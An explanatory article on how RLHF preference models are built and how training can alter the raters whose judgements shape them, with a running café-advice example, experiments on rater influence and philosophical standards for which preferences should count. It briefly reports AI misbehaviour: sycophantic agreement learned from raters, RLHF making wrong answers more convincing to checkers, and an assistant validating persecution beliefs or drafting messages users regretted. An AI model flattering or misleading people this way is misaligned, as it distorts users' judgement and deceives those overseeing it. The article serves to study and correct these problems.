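# Checking and correcting a learned model of human preferences when training has shaped its raters

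## How a preference model is built and how training reaches back to its raters

A preference model, also called a reward model, is trained on people's judgements to score an AI system's outputs by how much people would prefer them. AI developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down in advance what makes an output good, such as breaking bad news kindly or pitching an explanation at the right level. The people who supply the judgements are its raters, though in some projects an AI model does part of the rating.

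Preference models are part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions by imitating good examples. They then collect raters' comparisons of the model's answers and fit a preference model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Researchers call the model trained in this last step the policy. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers also train on whether the answer is correct, so preference models matter most where no such check exists.

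The method works best if raters' preferences stay the same while the model changes, and they may not. Instructions, working conditions and long exposure to a model's outputs can all alter what raters prefer. A developer who suspects a fault in a preference model would ordinarily check it against new ratings, but if training has changed the raters, the new ratings will reflect the same change.

### The advice assistant

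In an invented example, a company runs an assistant that gives advice on work, money and family. A user writes that she is thinking of leaving a steady job to open a café with her brother and is fairly sure it is the right move. The assistant produces two answers with the same correct facts about leases, savings and how often small restaurants close, but one supports her plan and the other advises her to wait a year. The company asks its raters to choose the more helpful answer.

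Many raters choose the supportive answer. Some may do so because it agrees with the user, a tendency known as agreement bias, and a policy that learns this tendency is sycophantic. Lambert's *Preference Data* treats sycophancy as a human trait that developers seldom think to cover in their labelling criteria. But a rater could also have a good reason, such as that the user has plainly thought the matter through and now needs practical help. Since the two answers are equally accurate, checking the facts cannot show which reason a rater had.

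### From comparisons to scores

Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. Developers usually then reduce this rating to a choice of one answer over the other. The choice is relative, so the rater picks one even if both answers are poor.

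The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each answer a positive strength and takes the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B to be A's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the share becomes

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. To go from a win rate back to a score difference, take the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters choose A in 60 comparisons out of 100, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and r(A) − r(B) = ln 1.5, about 0.41. A win rate of 75 per cent gives ln 3, about 1.10.

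Only differences between scores have meaning. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged (Lambert, *Reward Modeling*), so pairwise data identify only relative rewards (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In practice, if both answers in every pair support the user's plan, the ratings contain no direct evidence of how raters would have judged a frank answer.

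The preference model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r. For each comparison they compute a loss, −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where the sigmoid gives the model's probability for the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. Developers adjust the model to lower the average loss over all comparisons, and can then use it to score answers that nobody has rated.

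This procedure doesn't record why a rater chose as they did. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the single score compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone and length together with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they used. The theory assumes a true reward behind the choices, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers have no access to it.

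### Training the policy on the scores

Suppose developers trained the policy simply to get the highest score. It would end up giving one answer to each prompt, the top-scoring one, or a handful if several tied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this collapse would follow even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting policy. They measure the departure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and multiply it by a number β (beta). The policy that maximises average score minus this penalty has an exact form:

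new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

y is any possible output for a given prompt, r(y) is its score, and Z is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all outputs. Dividing by Z (renormalising) makes the new probabilities add up to one. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

β sets how much extra score is needed to justify a given departure from the starting policy, so a larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the starting one. Suppose the starting policy produces two answers equally often, and their scores differ by 0.41, the difference that came from a 60 per cent win rate. With β = 1, the trained policy produces the preferred answer 1.5 times as often as the other. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 2.25, and with β = 2 it is about 1.22.

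Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the scores as evidence. On that reading, the evidence consists of raters' choices, and the formula treats them as reliable. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is also needed because a preference model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it was fitted on. The penalty limits how far a faulty score can move the policy, but does not correct the fault. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) observes that policy training can amplify the preference model's errors by favouring outputs that the model overvalues.

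Some developers skip the separate preference model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, using the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced. The policy then contains an implicit preference model, and a bias in the raters still enters through the comparisons.

### Two rounds of the loop

Developers usually repeat this process in rounds, and a project may have many. In each round, they collect ratings, fit the preference model and train the policy. Lambert describes vendors who deliver ratings in weekly batches and mentions the 14 stages of data collection behind Meta's Llama 2. Models differ in how they write, so ratings of the current model's answers are more useful for training it than ratings of another model's. Developers therefore keep showing raters the latest outputs, which means each policy largely determines what its raters read next.

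In the first round at the advice company, the starting policy sometimes supports users' plans and sometimes argues against them. Raters slightly prefer the supportive answers, so the preference model scores those answers somewhat higher, and training makes them more common.

In the second round, the raters compare answers from the new policy. Most pairs now contain two supportive answers, so the ratings provide plenty of information about degrees of warmth but little about whether to support the plan at all. After weeks of reading supportive answers, the raters may also have come to see that tone as ordinary competence, and an answer advising the user to wait may seem cold to them. The company may also have rewritten the raters' instructions, using high-scoring answers from the first round as examples. The company then fits a second preference model to the raters' choices from the second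 round.

If the company tests that model on ratings it held back from the same people, the model may do very well, because the raters and the policy have moved in the same direction. Lambert calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since it measures how well a model predicts choices, not whether a policy trained on it will be any good. It is an even weaker proxy when training has changed the raters.

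*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model that gives some idea of where such a loop could lead. In the model, a generator produces several candidates and users pick one. They are more likely to pick a candidate that fits their current preferences. The generator retrains on the picks. The users' preferences then move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new outputs, and the cycle repeats.

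When the picks are the only training data, the system can settle in many different states. In each, the generator produces only one kind of output, and users' preferences match it exactly. An output takes over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the generator and users' preferences, so the outcome depends on the starting point. If each round also includes enough fixed reference data from outside the loop, the system reaches the same outcome from any starting point.

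These results are about equations. Wei and colleagues assume that preferences drift towards outputs, and they support this by citing experiments such as one in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions. Their users also select training examples directly, with no preference model in between. A single outcome isn't necessarily a good one, because it depends on the reference data, which someone has to choose. The paper treats that choice as a way to steer the system.

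Computer scientists study the general problem as performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data it later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a model retrained on the new data shifts the data again, so the same problem soon returns. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) separates shifts caused by a learner's own actions from those that come from outside. For example, raters at the advice company might grow wary of café plans because a recession has begun. The company would probably want its assistant to follow that change, but the change would show up in the ratings the same way as one caused by training.

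### Random error, real disagreement and shared bias

Ratings can mislead in ways that call for different remedies, and the win rate alone does not distinguish them.

Random error is the easiest kind to deal with. Raters sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button, but if these slips are independent and favour neither side, they cancel out as ratings accumulate. Guessing does a little more harm. If raters guess on one comparison in five, a true win rate of 60 per cent shows up as 58 per cent. This shrinks the difference between the two answers' scores but doesn't change their order.

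When raters really disagree, there is no error to remove. Suppose half the raters firmly believe that an adviser should support a considered plan and half firmly believe that an adviser should test it. The win rate is 50 per cent and the score difference is zero, just as if every rater had been indifferent. Raters often disagree, for whatever reason. Korbak and colleagues cite two early projects in which raters agreed with one another on 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons, and conclude that this diversity makes the idea of a ground truth for the preference model problematic.

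Shared bias is an error that many raters make in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate its effect when raters' judgement shifts under strain. If a fraction f of the ratings come from affected raters, and the strain raises their probability of choosing answer A by δ, then A's overall win rate rises by f × δ. For example, if a fifth of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points, a true win rate of 50 per cent becomes 53, and the preference model learns a score difference of about 0.12 between two answers that unaffected raters would rank equally. Collecting ten times as many ratings would only estimate the 53 per cent more precisely. The bias arises whenever the same conditions push raters the same way, even if the raters do not influence one another.

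Quality checks based on agreement between raters do not remove such a bias and can reward it, because raters who all favour the supportive answer for being supportive agree perfectly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in a working system. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in ratings leaned in a consistent direction in two preference datasets, which is some evidence that it is more than noise.

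Collecting more ratings reduces random error, and comparing raters can reveal disagreement. A bias that all the raters share shows up only when their judgements are compared with those made by other people or under other conditions.

### Why revision has to work from within

Preferences have no fixed reference point like the freezing point of water, which a laboratory can use to check a thermometer. Each substitute the advice company might try depends on someone's judgement. Experienced counsellors could review the answers, but they have their own views about how far an adviser should defer. The company could ask users how satisfied they were, but a user may well be satisfied because the assistant agreed with her. An AI judge has usually learned from human ratings itself. A written principle such as "respect the user's autonomy" reflects its author's judgement, and a person still has to decide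 what it requires in the case of the café. Even what later happens to the café is weak evidence, since good advice can precede a failure and someone must still decide how much the failure mattered.

The company therefore has to use some judgements to correct others, while treating none as permanently beyond question. The judgements are suspect for different reasons and to different degrees, so using them to check one another need not be circular. Ratings that the company recorded before the first round cannot reflect exposure to the trained policy. People who have never worked on the assistant have read less of its output, and perhaps none. A rater who sees the user's circumstances but not her stated leaning cannot prefer an answer because it agrees with that leaning.

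Each of these has a drawback. Old ratings may be out of date, newcomers may lack skill, and hiding the user's leaning removes information a good adviser would want. Still, if less exposed judgements differ from those of the current raters, the company knows the difference needs explaining, even before it knows which side is right. If every available group shares the bias, the comparison will miss it. How far the company can trust a comparison therefore depends on how exposed each group is, so the company needs to know what its raters have read, what instructions they followed and how long they have been doing the work.

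## Finding out how training has changed the raters

The advice company can start with its records of each version of the raters' guidelines, the screens they used, their shifts and the answers they read. Training can alter ratings through all of these, and through the raters' knowledge that they are training an AI. Each influence tends to produce a different pattern in the data, so it helps to know when each condition changed and for which raters.

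### Instructions and the wording of the question

Instructions are meant to change ratings. A company may tell raters to favour practical next steps, for example, so that they apply its standard instead of their own. Problems arise when new wording changes ratings in ways nobody intended, or when raters keep applying a standard the company has dropped.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such changes can affect people's choices. Participants learned a scoring system in which, for example, each move subtracts a point and reaching the destination adds 50, then compared pairs of short paths that a delivery vehicle took across a grid. The researchers therefore knew the true reward, which developers normally do not.

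Even people who agree on the scoring can compare two paths in different ways. One way is to add up the points earned along each path, a quantity called partial return. Another is to ask how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving. This quantity, regret, is the sum over all moves of

V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the highest total the vehicle could expect from position s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest it could expect after making move a there. A perfect move adds nothing to regret. A third quantity, the change in expected return, is the points earned plus V* at the end of the path minus V* at the start. If every move has a certain result, this equals regret with the sign reversed, so both rules favour the same path. They can disagree when luck plays a part, because a good decision can turn out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call each rule a preference model, but they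 mean an assumption about how people choose, not a model fitted to score outputs.

The researchers tried three interventions. They showed one group each path's partial return or regret beside the path, without telling participants to use the number. They taught a second group to calculate one of the quantities and gave them practice with feedback. For a third group, they changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to one asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

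The researchers then measured how well the intended rule predicted people's choices. They also fitted a reward function to those choices and checked how often it led to near-optimal driving under the true scoring. The table compares each intervention with its control group.

| Intervention | Intended rule | People (intervention / control) | Did choices move towards the rule? | Was the learned reward better? |
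|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule, then rating a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule, then rating a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
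| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Changing the question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Changing the question, in a game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing raters the quantity is only a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate it would already have the reward. Teaching is more practical, but it did not always help. People who learned to judge by partial return followed the rule closely, but the reward fitted to their choices was worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering a reward from such choices. They conclude that all the training interventions improved the learned reward, but this result contradicts that.

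The new game replaced the delivery vehicle with a spaceship and changed the scoring. People who had learned partial return carried the rule over, but those who had learned regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. They also note that the control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

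Changing the question had smaller effects. In the game with chance, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move people towards the change in expected return, but it produced a significant shift towards regret instead. Most groups had nine or ten people, each making about 50 choices, so these results are better evidence that wording can matter than of how much it matters.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward. That description fits a game in which everyone has learned the same scoring, but elsewhere a developer would find it hard to confirm that only the expression had changed. Suppose the advice company tells raters to "respect the user's decision", and the supportive answer's win rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Raters may be following the instruction while still privately favouring caution,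 or they may have come to believe that supportive advice is better. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the preference model learns the same score difference of about 0.41.

The company can learn more by giving a random half of its raters the old wording again. If the win rate among them falls to 50 per cent, the instruction probably changed only what they expressed. If it stays at 60 per cent, they may have changed their minds or formed a habit, and the company cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

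The effect of new instructions usually appears as a jump in the ratings on the day the wording changed, in new and experienced raters alike. A new policy released that day could produce a similar jump, so the safest first check is to randomly assign raters the old or new wording and have both groups rate the same pairs.

### Knowing that the answers train an AI

People may also answer differently because they know an AI will learn from their answers. A rater might enjoy encouragement from a friend but think an assistant used by thousands of people should be more cautious. Her ratings would then reflect her view of how AI should behave rather than her own taste in advice.

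*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this effect with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Neither player gets anything after a rejection, so someone who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Participants played 24 rounds as the responder, half with a partner described as an AI and half with one described as another person. They received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers classed offers of $3 or less as unfair. Participants received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents.

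In the first experiment, 110 participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. A control group of 103 heard nothing about training. The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01), while the two groups treated fair offers alike. The training group might have acted out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would pay them better later.

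A second experiment tested that explanation. In it, 127 people trained an AI for themselves, 107 trained one that only other participants would meet, and 101 formed a control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001) and did not differ significantly from each other. They also rejected more fair offers than the control group, apparently because of a difference in how often the groups rejected $4 offers. An article from TRIADS, the university institute that helped fund the work, reports similar results when participants were told that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

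People who change their behaviour when training an AI can keep behaving that way after they stop training it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people rejected unfair offers in a game more often when they knew their answers would train an AI. When participants later played again, knowing their answers would not train an AI, those who had previously trained one still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman, Ho and Kool interpret this as a habit.

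It's less clear why people did this. The team did not ask participants about their motives, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the researchers' university, WashU. In the article, Kool suggests that the setting may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) looked for signs of deliberation in three further experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* In these, the AI would learn to respond to proposals that participants made later, so participants who planned ahead could profit by teaching it to accept low offers. They still rejected unfair offers, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition.

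The ultimatum game differs greatly from rating advice. It has a familiar fairness norm and a small cash cost, and participants had to guess how the AI would learn from them. Still, the experiments raise a difficulty for the advice company, because all its raters know what their answers are for. If this knowledge changes their choices, it has probably done so since the first day. All their ratings, including those recorded before the first round, would then differ by a constant amount from judgements made for other purposes.

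To test whether people answer differently when they think they are training an assistant, the company can recruit new people and tell a random half that their answers will be used for training. It can tell the other half that their answers are for research only, provided it keeps those answers out of training. Reassigning experienced raters to the research group would be a weaker test, because they may bring their habits with them. A difference between the groups would not mean that the training group is wrong, since the company may well want people's views on how an AI should advise others.

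### AI suggestions on the raters' screens

To save time, a company may show raters an AI's suggested answer and ask them to confirm or correct it. Checking the answer takes more effort than accepting it, which usually takes one click. When many raters see the same suggestion, its mistakes can become a shared bias.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how 2,784 participants checked suggestions presented as an AI's. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether the suggested greenhouse gas figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and knew the right answers. They randomly varied three conditions. Some participants who flagged an error also had to enter the correct value. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing among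 the most accurate tenth.

Beck and colleagues scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which carried a wrong suggestion. Participants who had to enter a correct value made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was no lower. Their raw accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a clear effect.

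Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views, which suggests that a typical group of online workers may lean towards accepting suggestions. Attitudes were not assigned at random, so something else about these people could explain part of the difference.

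Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many errors people would have made without them. The 31 per cent figure may mostly reflect how hard those tables were. People spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, so response times did not help reveal the problem.

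Preference ratings have no answer key, so a developer cannot count accepted errors as Beck and colleagues did. Suppose the advice company pre-selects the answer that its first preference model scores higher, and this is always the supportive one. Raters working alone would choose the supportive answer half the time. If they accept the suggestion without thinking in one comparison out of five and judge the rest for themselves, the supportive answer wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent, of the comparisons. The second preference model then learns a score difference of 0.41 in favour of the supportive answer, entirely because of the first model's suggestions.

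If suggestions are influencing raters, raters will agree with a suggestion more often when they can see it. The company can test this by hiding suggestions on a random share of comparisons, or by pre-selecting the other answer on some of them, and checking whether raters' choices change. It should also check whether disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. If raters must write a justification only when they overrule the suggestion, many will probably overrule it less often.

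### Working conditions

A tired or distressed rater may judge the same two answers differently from a rested one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe this by letting an answer's score depend on the rater's state s, which covers mood, attention and self-control at the time:

P(A preferred to B, in state s) = sigmoid(r(A, s) − r(B, s)).

The preference model is not given s, so it learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in which people rated. Suppose rested raters choose the supportive answer 50 per cent of the time (a score difference of zero) and strained raters choose it 70 per cent of the time (a score difference of about 0.85). If half the ratings come from each state, the overall win rate is 60 per cent and the preference model learns a score difference of 0.41, which matches neither group.

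Raters may build up psychological strain from other work for the same vendor, such as labelling violent or abusive material, and carry its effects into their preference ratings. The answers they compare may also be distressing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference rating.

They also suggest checking a trained model's answers for intense emotional validation, which they suspect strained raters may reward. They would measure how early it appears, how strong it is and how much of an answer it takes up before any redirection. In the café case, three sentences of reassurance before any mention of the lease would score higher than a brief acknowledgement of the user's hopes. Sentiment scores alone could fail to show the difference, since both answers may be warm.

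All of this remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five testable predictions and outline an audit and a pilot study, but they say that their measure of validation still needs testing. Many models also give warm answers for other reasons, including agreement bias in well-rested raters.

The company is better placed than outside researchers to test whether strain affects raters' choices, because it can record shifts, breaks and previous tasks, which public datasets usually lack. If strain does matter, the same person's choices should change late in a shift or after a distressing batch, then return to normal after rest. The company must first randomize the order of comparisons, or it may mistake the effect of a run of difficult questions for fatigue.

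### Exposure to the model's outputs

Reading thousands of answers could change raters even if their instructions and working conditions stayed the same. A supportive tone may start to seem normal, as in the second round at the advice company, or the answers may persuade raters that people should take more risks. In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them. But most of the evidence on how models influence people concerns users rather than raters.

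In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer assistant. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead to situational disempowerment, their term for a user forming false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really her own, or acting against her values. Asking for guidance does not count in itself. Since transcripts seldom show what a user goes on to think or do, the researchers mainly rated the potential for these outcomes.

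Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, which are close to the topics the advice assistant covers. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it declared a partner "toxic" or wrote complete personal messages, which users appeared to send word for word.

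Users who left feedback gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts written for the test, it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for disempowerment.

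High approval doesn't prove that the assistant changed users' standards, because users may simply have received the help they wanted. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. The share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they cannot tell whether the assistant, users' trust in it or the mix of people leaving feedback had changed. The advice company would face the same uncertainty if its ratings changed while raters were joining and leaving.

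Paid raters may be less affected than these users because they are reading about someone else's café, so they have less at stake and nobody is flattering them. But they could be more affected if they read far more answers than any user does, including many they would never have asked for. The finding about approval probably carries over best, because a thumbs-up and a preference rating are both quick judgements made soon after reading. If people can approve of an answer that distorts their judgement, the company will not learn of the distortion from their ratings. Asking raters whether they feel influenced is also a weak check, since some users recognised the problem only after acting on the advice.

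It is harder to say whether weeks of rating shift a person's standards, because the Claude.ai conversations came from users, not from people employed to compare answers. If rating does have this effect, raters' standards should move closer to the current policy's style as they read more answers. To test this, the company can give new and long-serving raters the same pairs without telling them which answers came from the current policy. It should then compare the long-serving raters' judgements with their own early ratings, because people who disliked the supportive style may have left. Any remaining difference could reflect experience, since a rater who has read hundreds of business plans may have good reason to judge them differently.

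### Where to look first

Several of these influences may act at once. If the advice company introduced new guidelines, a new policy and pre-selected answers in the same week, the timing of a shift would provide little evidence of its cause. Changing one condition for a random group of raters provides much stronger evidence.

| Channel | Likely trace in the ratings | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question wording | A jump when the wording changes, in new and experienced raters alike | Assign the old and new wordings at random and use the same pairs |
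| Knowing that answers train an AI | A constant difference from judgements made for other purposes, present from the first round | Recruit new people and truthfully tell a random half that their answers will not train an AI |
| AI suggestions | More agreement with a suggestion when raters can see it | Hide or reverse suggestions on a random share of comparisons |
| Working conditions | Changes within one person late in a shift or after distressing work, with recovery after rest | Randomise the order of comparisons and compare each rater's rested and strained ratings |
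| Exposure to outputs | A gradual move towards the policy's style as raters read more answers | Give new and long-serving raters the same pairs, then compare long-serving raters with their own early ratings |

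## Deciding which preferences should count

Once the advice company knows how training changed its raters, it still has to decide whether to undo the change. Some of the change may reflect experience worth keeping. To decide, the company needs a standard for which preferences its model should learn.

### Four possible standards

The company could use the preferences its raters had before they read any of the trained policy's answers, but this would discard anything they have learned since. Using their current preferences instead would keep what they have learned and respect their freedom to change their minds. However, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that a system that optimises for people's current preferences may shift or manipulate those preferences.

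Another option is to use what raters would prefer if they had the relevant information and had thought it over. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial answer. It works when people change their minds because they have learned facts or reasoned better, since their later preference is better informed. But preferences also change when people drift, adapt to their surroundings or deliberately take up a new way of life. In those cases neither the earlier nor the later preference is better informed, and more information will not settle which to follow.

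The company could also ask what a good adviser should do, rather than what raters like, and answer according to norms that the people affected have agreed on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour this approach.

The choice of which preferences to count makes a practical difference. Suppose raters chose the supportive answer 50 per cent of the time before the first round and now choose it 70 per cent of the time, but choose it 55 per cent of the time after reading interviews with past users and spending an hour on the decision.

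| Standard | Result in the café case | Score difference | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences before exposure | 50 per cent choose the supportive answer | 0 | Leaves out what raters have learned |
| Current preferences | 70 per cent | 0.85 | May reflect the policy's influence |
| Preferences after informed reflection | 55 per cent | 0.20 | Training may also have changed how raters reflect |
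| Norms for the adviser's role | Possibly neither answer is good enough | None | People must agree on the norms and apply them |

If the starting policy gives both answers equally often and β is 1, training on current preferences makes the supportive answer 2.3 times as common as the cautious one. Training on the reflective preferences makes it only 1.2 times as common. Averaging the figures would still require the company to decide how much weight earlier and later preferences deserve.

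### When people want what they can get

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what is available. The fox's desires change to fit his situation through a process he neither notices nor controls. A Buddhist who trains himself to want less may end up with the same desires by choice.

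In *Sour Grapes*, Elster criticises utilitarian theories that judge social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. He asks why wants should be the criterion when the process that formed them may already have closed off some of the options. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, on this measure he loses nothing by going without them. And if people's wants could adapt without limit, any outcome would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying wants would give no guidance on which outcome to choose.

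The advice company has a similar problem. By the second round, its raters see few frank answers, and they may come to want the supportive ones that remain. If the first policy had favoured cautious answers, they might have come to want those instead. They would approve of the policy either way, so their approval after training cannot show which policy the company should have built.

Raters may not fit Elster's account of adaptive preferences exactly. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he meant an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Raters who seldom see a frank answer probably do not long for one, so habit seems a likelier explanation for their preferences. But habit creates the same problem for anyone who treats the raters' satisfaction as the goal.

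### Endorsing one's own preferences

People can disapprove of their own preferences, which suggests a way to decide which ones should count. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves us to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton.

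In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt says that people exercise free will by bringing their will into line with their second-order volitions. He adds that people can feel a lack of freedom even when the two agree, if they realise the match is "only a happy chance". A rater at the advice company might notice that warm answers win her over and wish they did not. Her ratings would then record a preference she rejects. If training also changed that wish, the conflict would disappear without her having resolved it herself.

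In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) argues that a desire becomes a reason to act only if the person endorses it on reflection, because people can step back from a desire and ask whether to follow it. Endorsement is reflective when the person gives it knowing what the preference implies and how it arose.

Korsgaard uses the example of a lawyer to illustrate why the origins of an attitude matter. The lawyer's client left his fortune to medical research, but she finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She is tempted to suppress it, though she disapproves of doing so. She accepts David Hume's explanation that she disapproves because unjust acts generally weaken the system of justice, but she believes that this secret act would not. Her disapproval now seems to her poorly grounded, and even if it is strong enough to stop her, she would get rid of it if she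 could.

Hume used reflection to ask whether people should welcome their moral feelings in general. Korsgaard, following Immanuel Kant, applies it to each motive a person acts on. On her approach, the advice company would ask raters about individual choices. A rater may sincerely approve of supporting people's plans and still decide, on rereading the two café answers, that she picked the wrong one.

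Endorsement can also be circular. Korsgaard retells a joke about a child who is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hates it. A rater who has come to value warmth may judge her preference for warm answers by asking whether it makes her a warmer adviser. Korsgaard thinks Hume escapes this circle because other people's disapproval affects us whether or not we think it justified, so we have a reason to be just that doesn't depend on already valuing justice. The company's raters have less of this protection if their colleagues have read the same answers, since those colleagues may have come to value warmth too.

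A rater's endorsement of a changed preference can be much weaker evidence that the preference is sound if exposure has also changed how raters reflect, even though the rater may be just as sincere. Suppose the company thinks a changed preference is equally likely to be sound or a product of exposure. If raters endorse 80 per cent of sound preferences and 20 per cent of products of exposure, an endorsement raises the probability that the preference is sound from 50 to 80 per cent. If exposure has changed how they reflect, so that they endorse 70 per cent of its products and still 80 per cent of sound preferences, an endorsement raises the probability only to about 53 per cent.

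### Norms for the adviser's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by questioning whether ratings express personal preferences. Developers often ask raters how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmless. The raters then judge how good it is as an answer of that kind, which may have little to do with what they would enjoy. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that would not settle whether a developer should offer one. On this view, ratings are evidence about the standard the system should follow.

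Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not presume to know what a person values. It recognises that some options are hard to compare, and it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests.

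By this ideal, both café answers may fall short, since one backs the plan and the other tells the user to wait. A better answer might set out what she and her brother would give up with each choice and leave the decision to her. Comparisons between the original answers would never show this, because raters must pick one of them. The company would have to change the question or add another answer.

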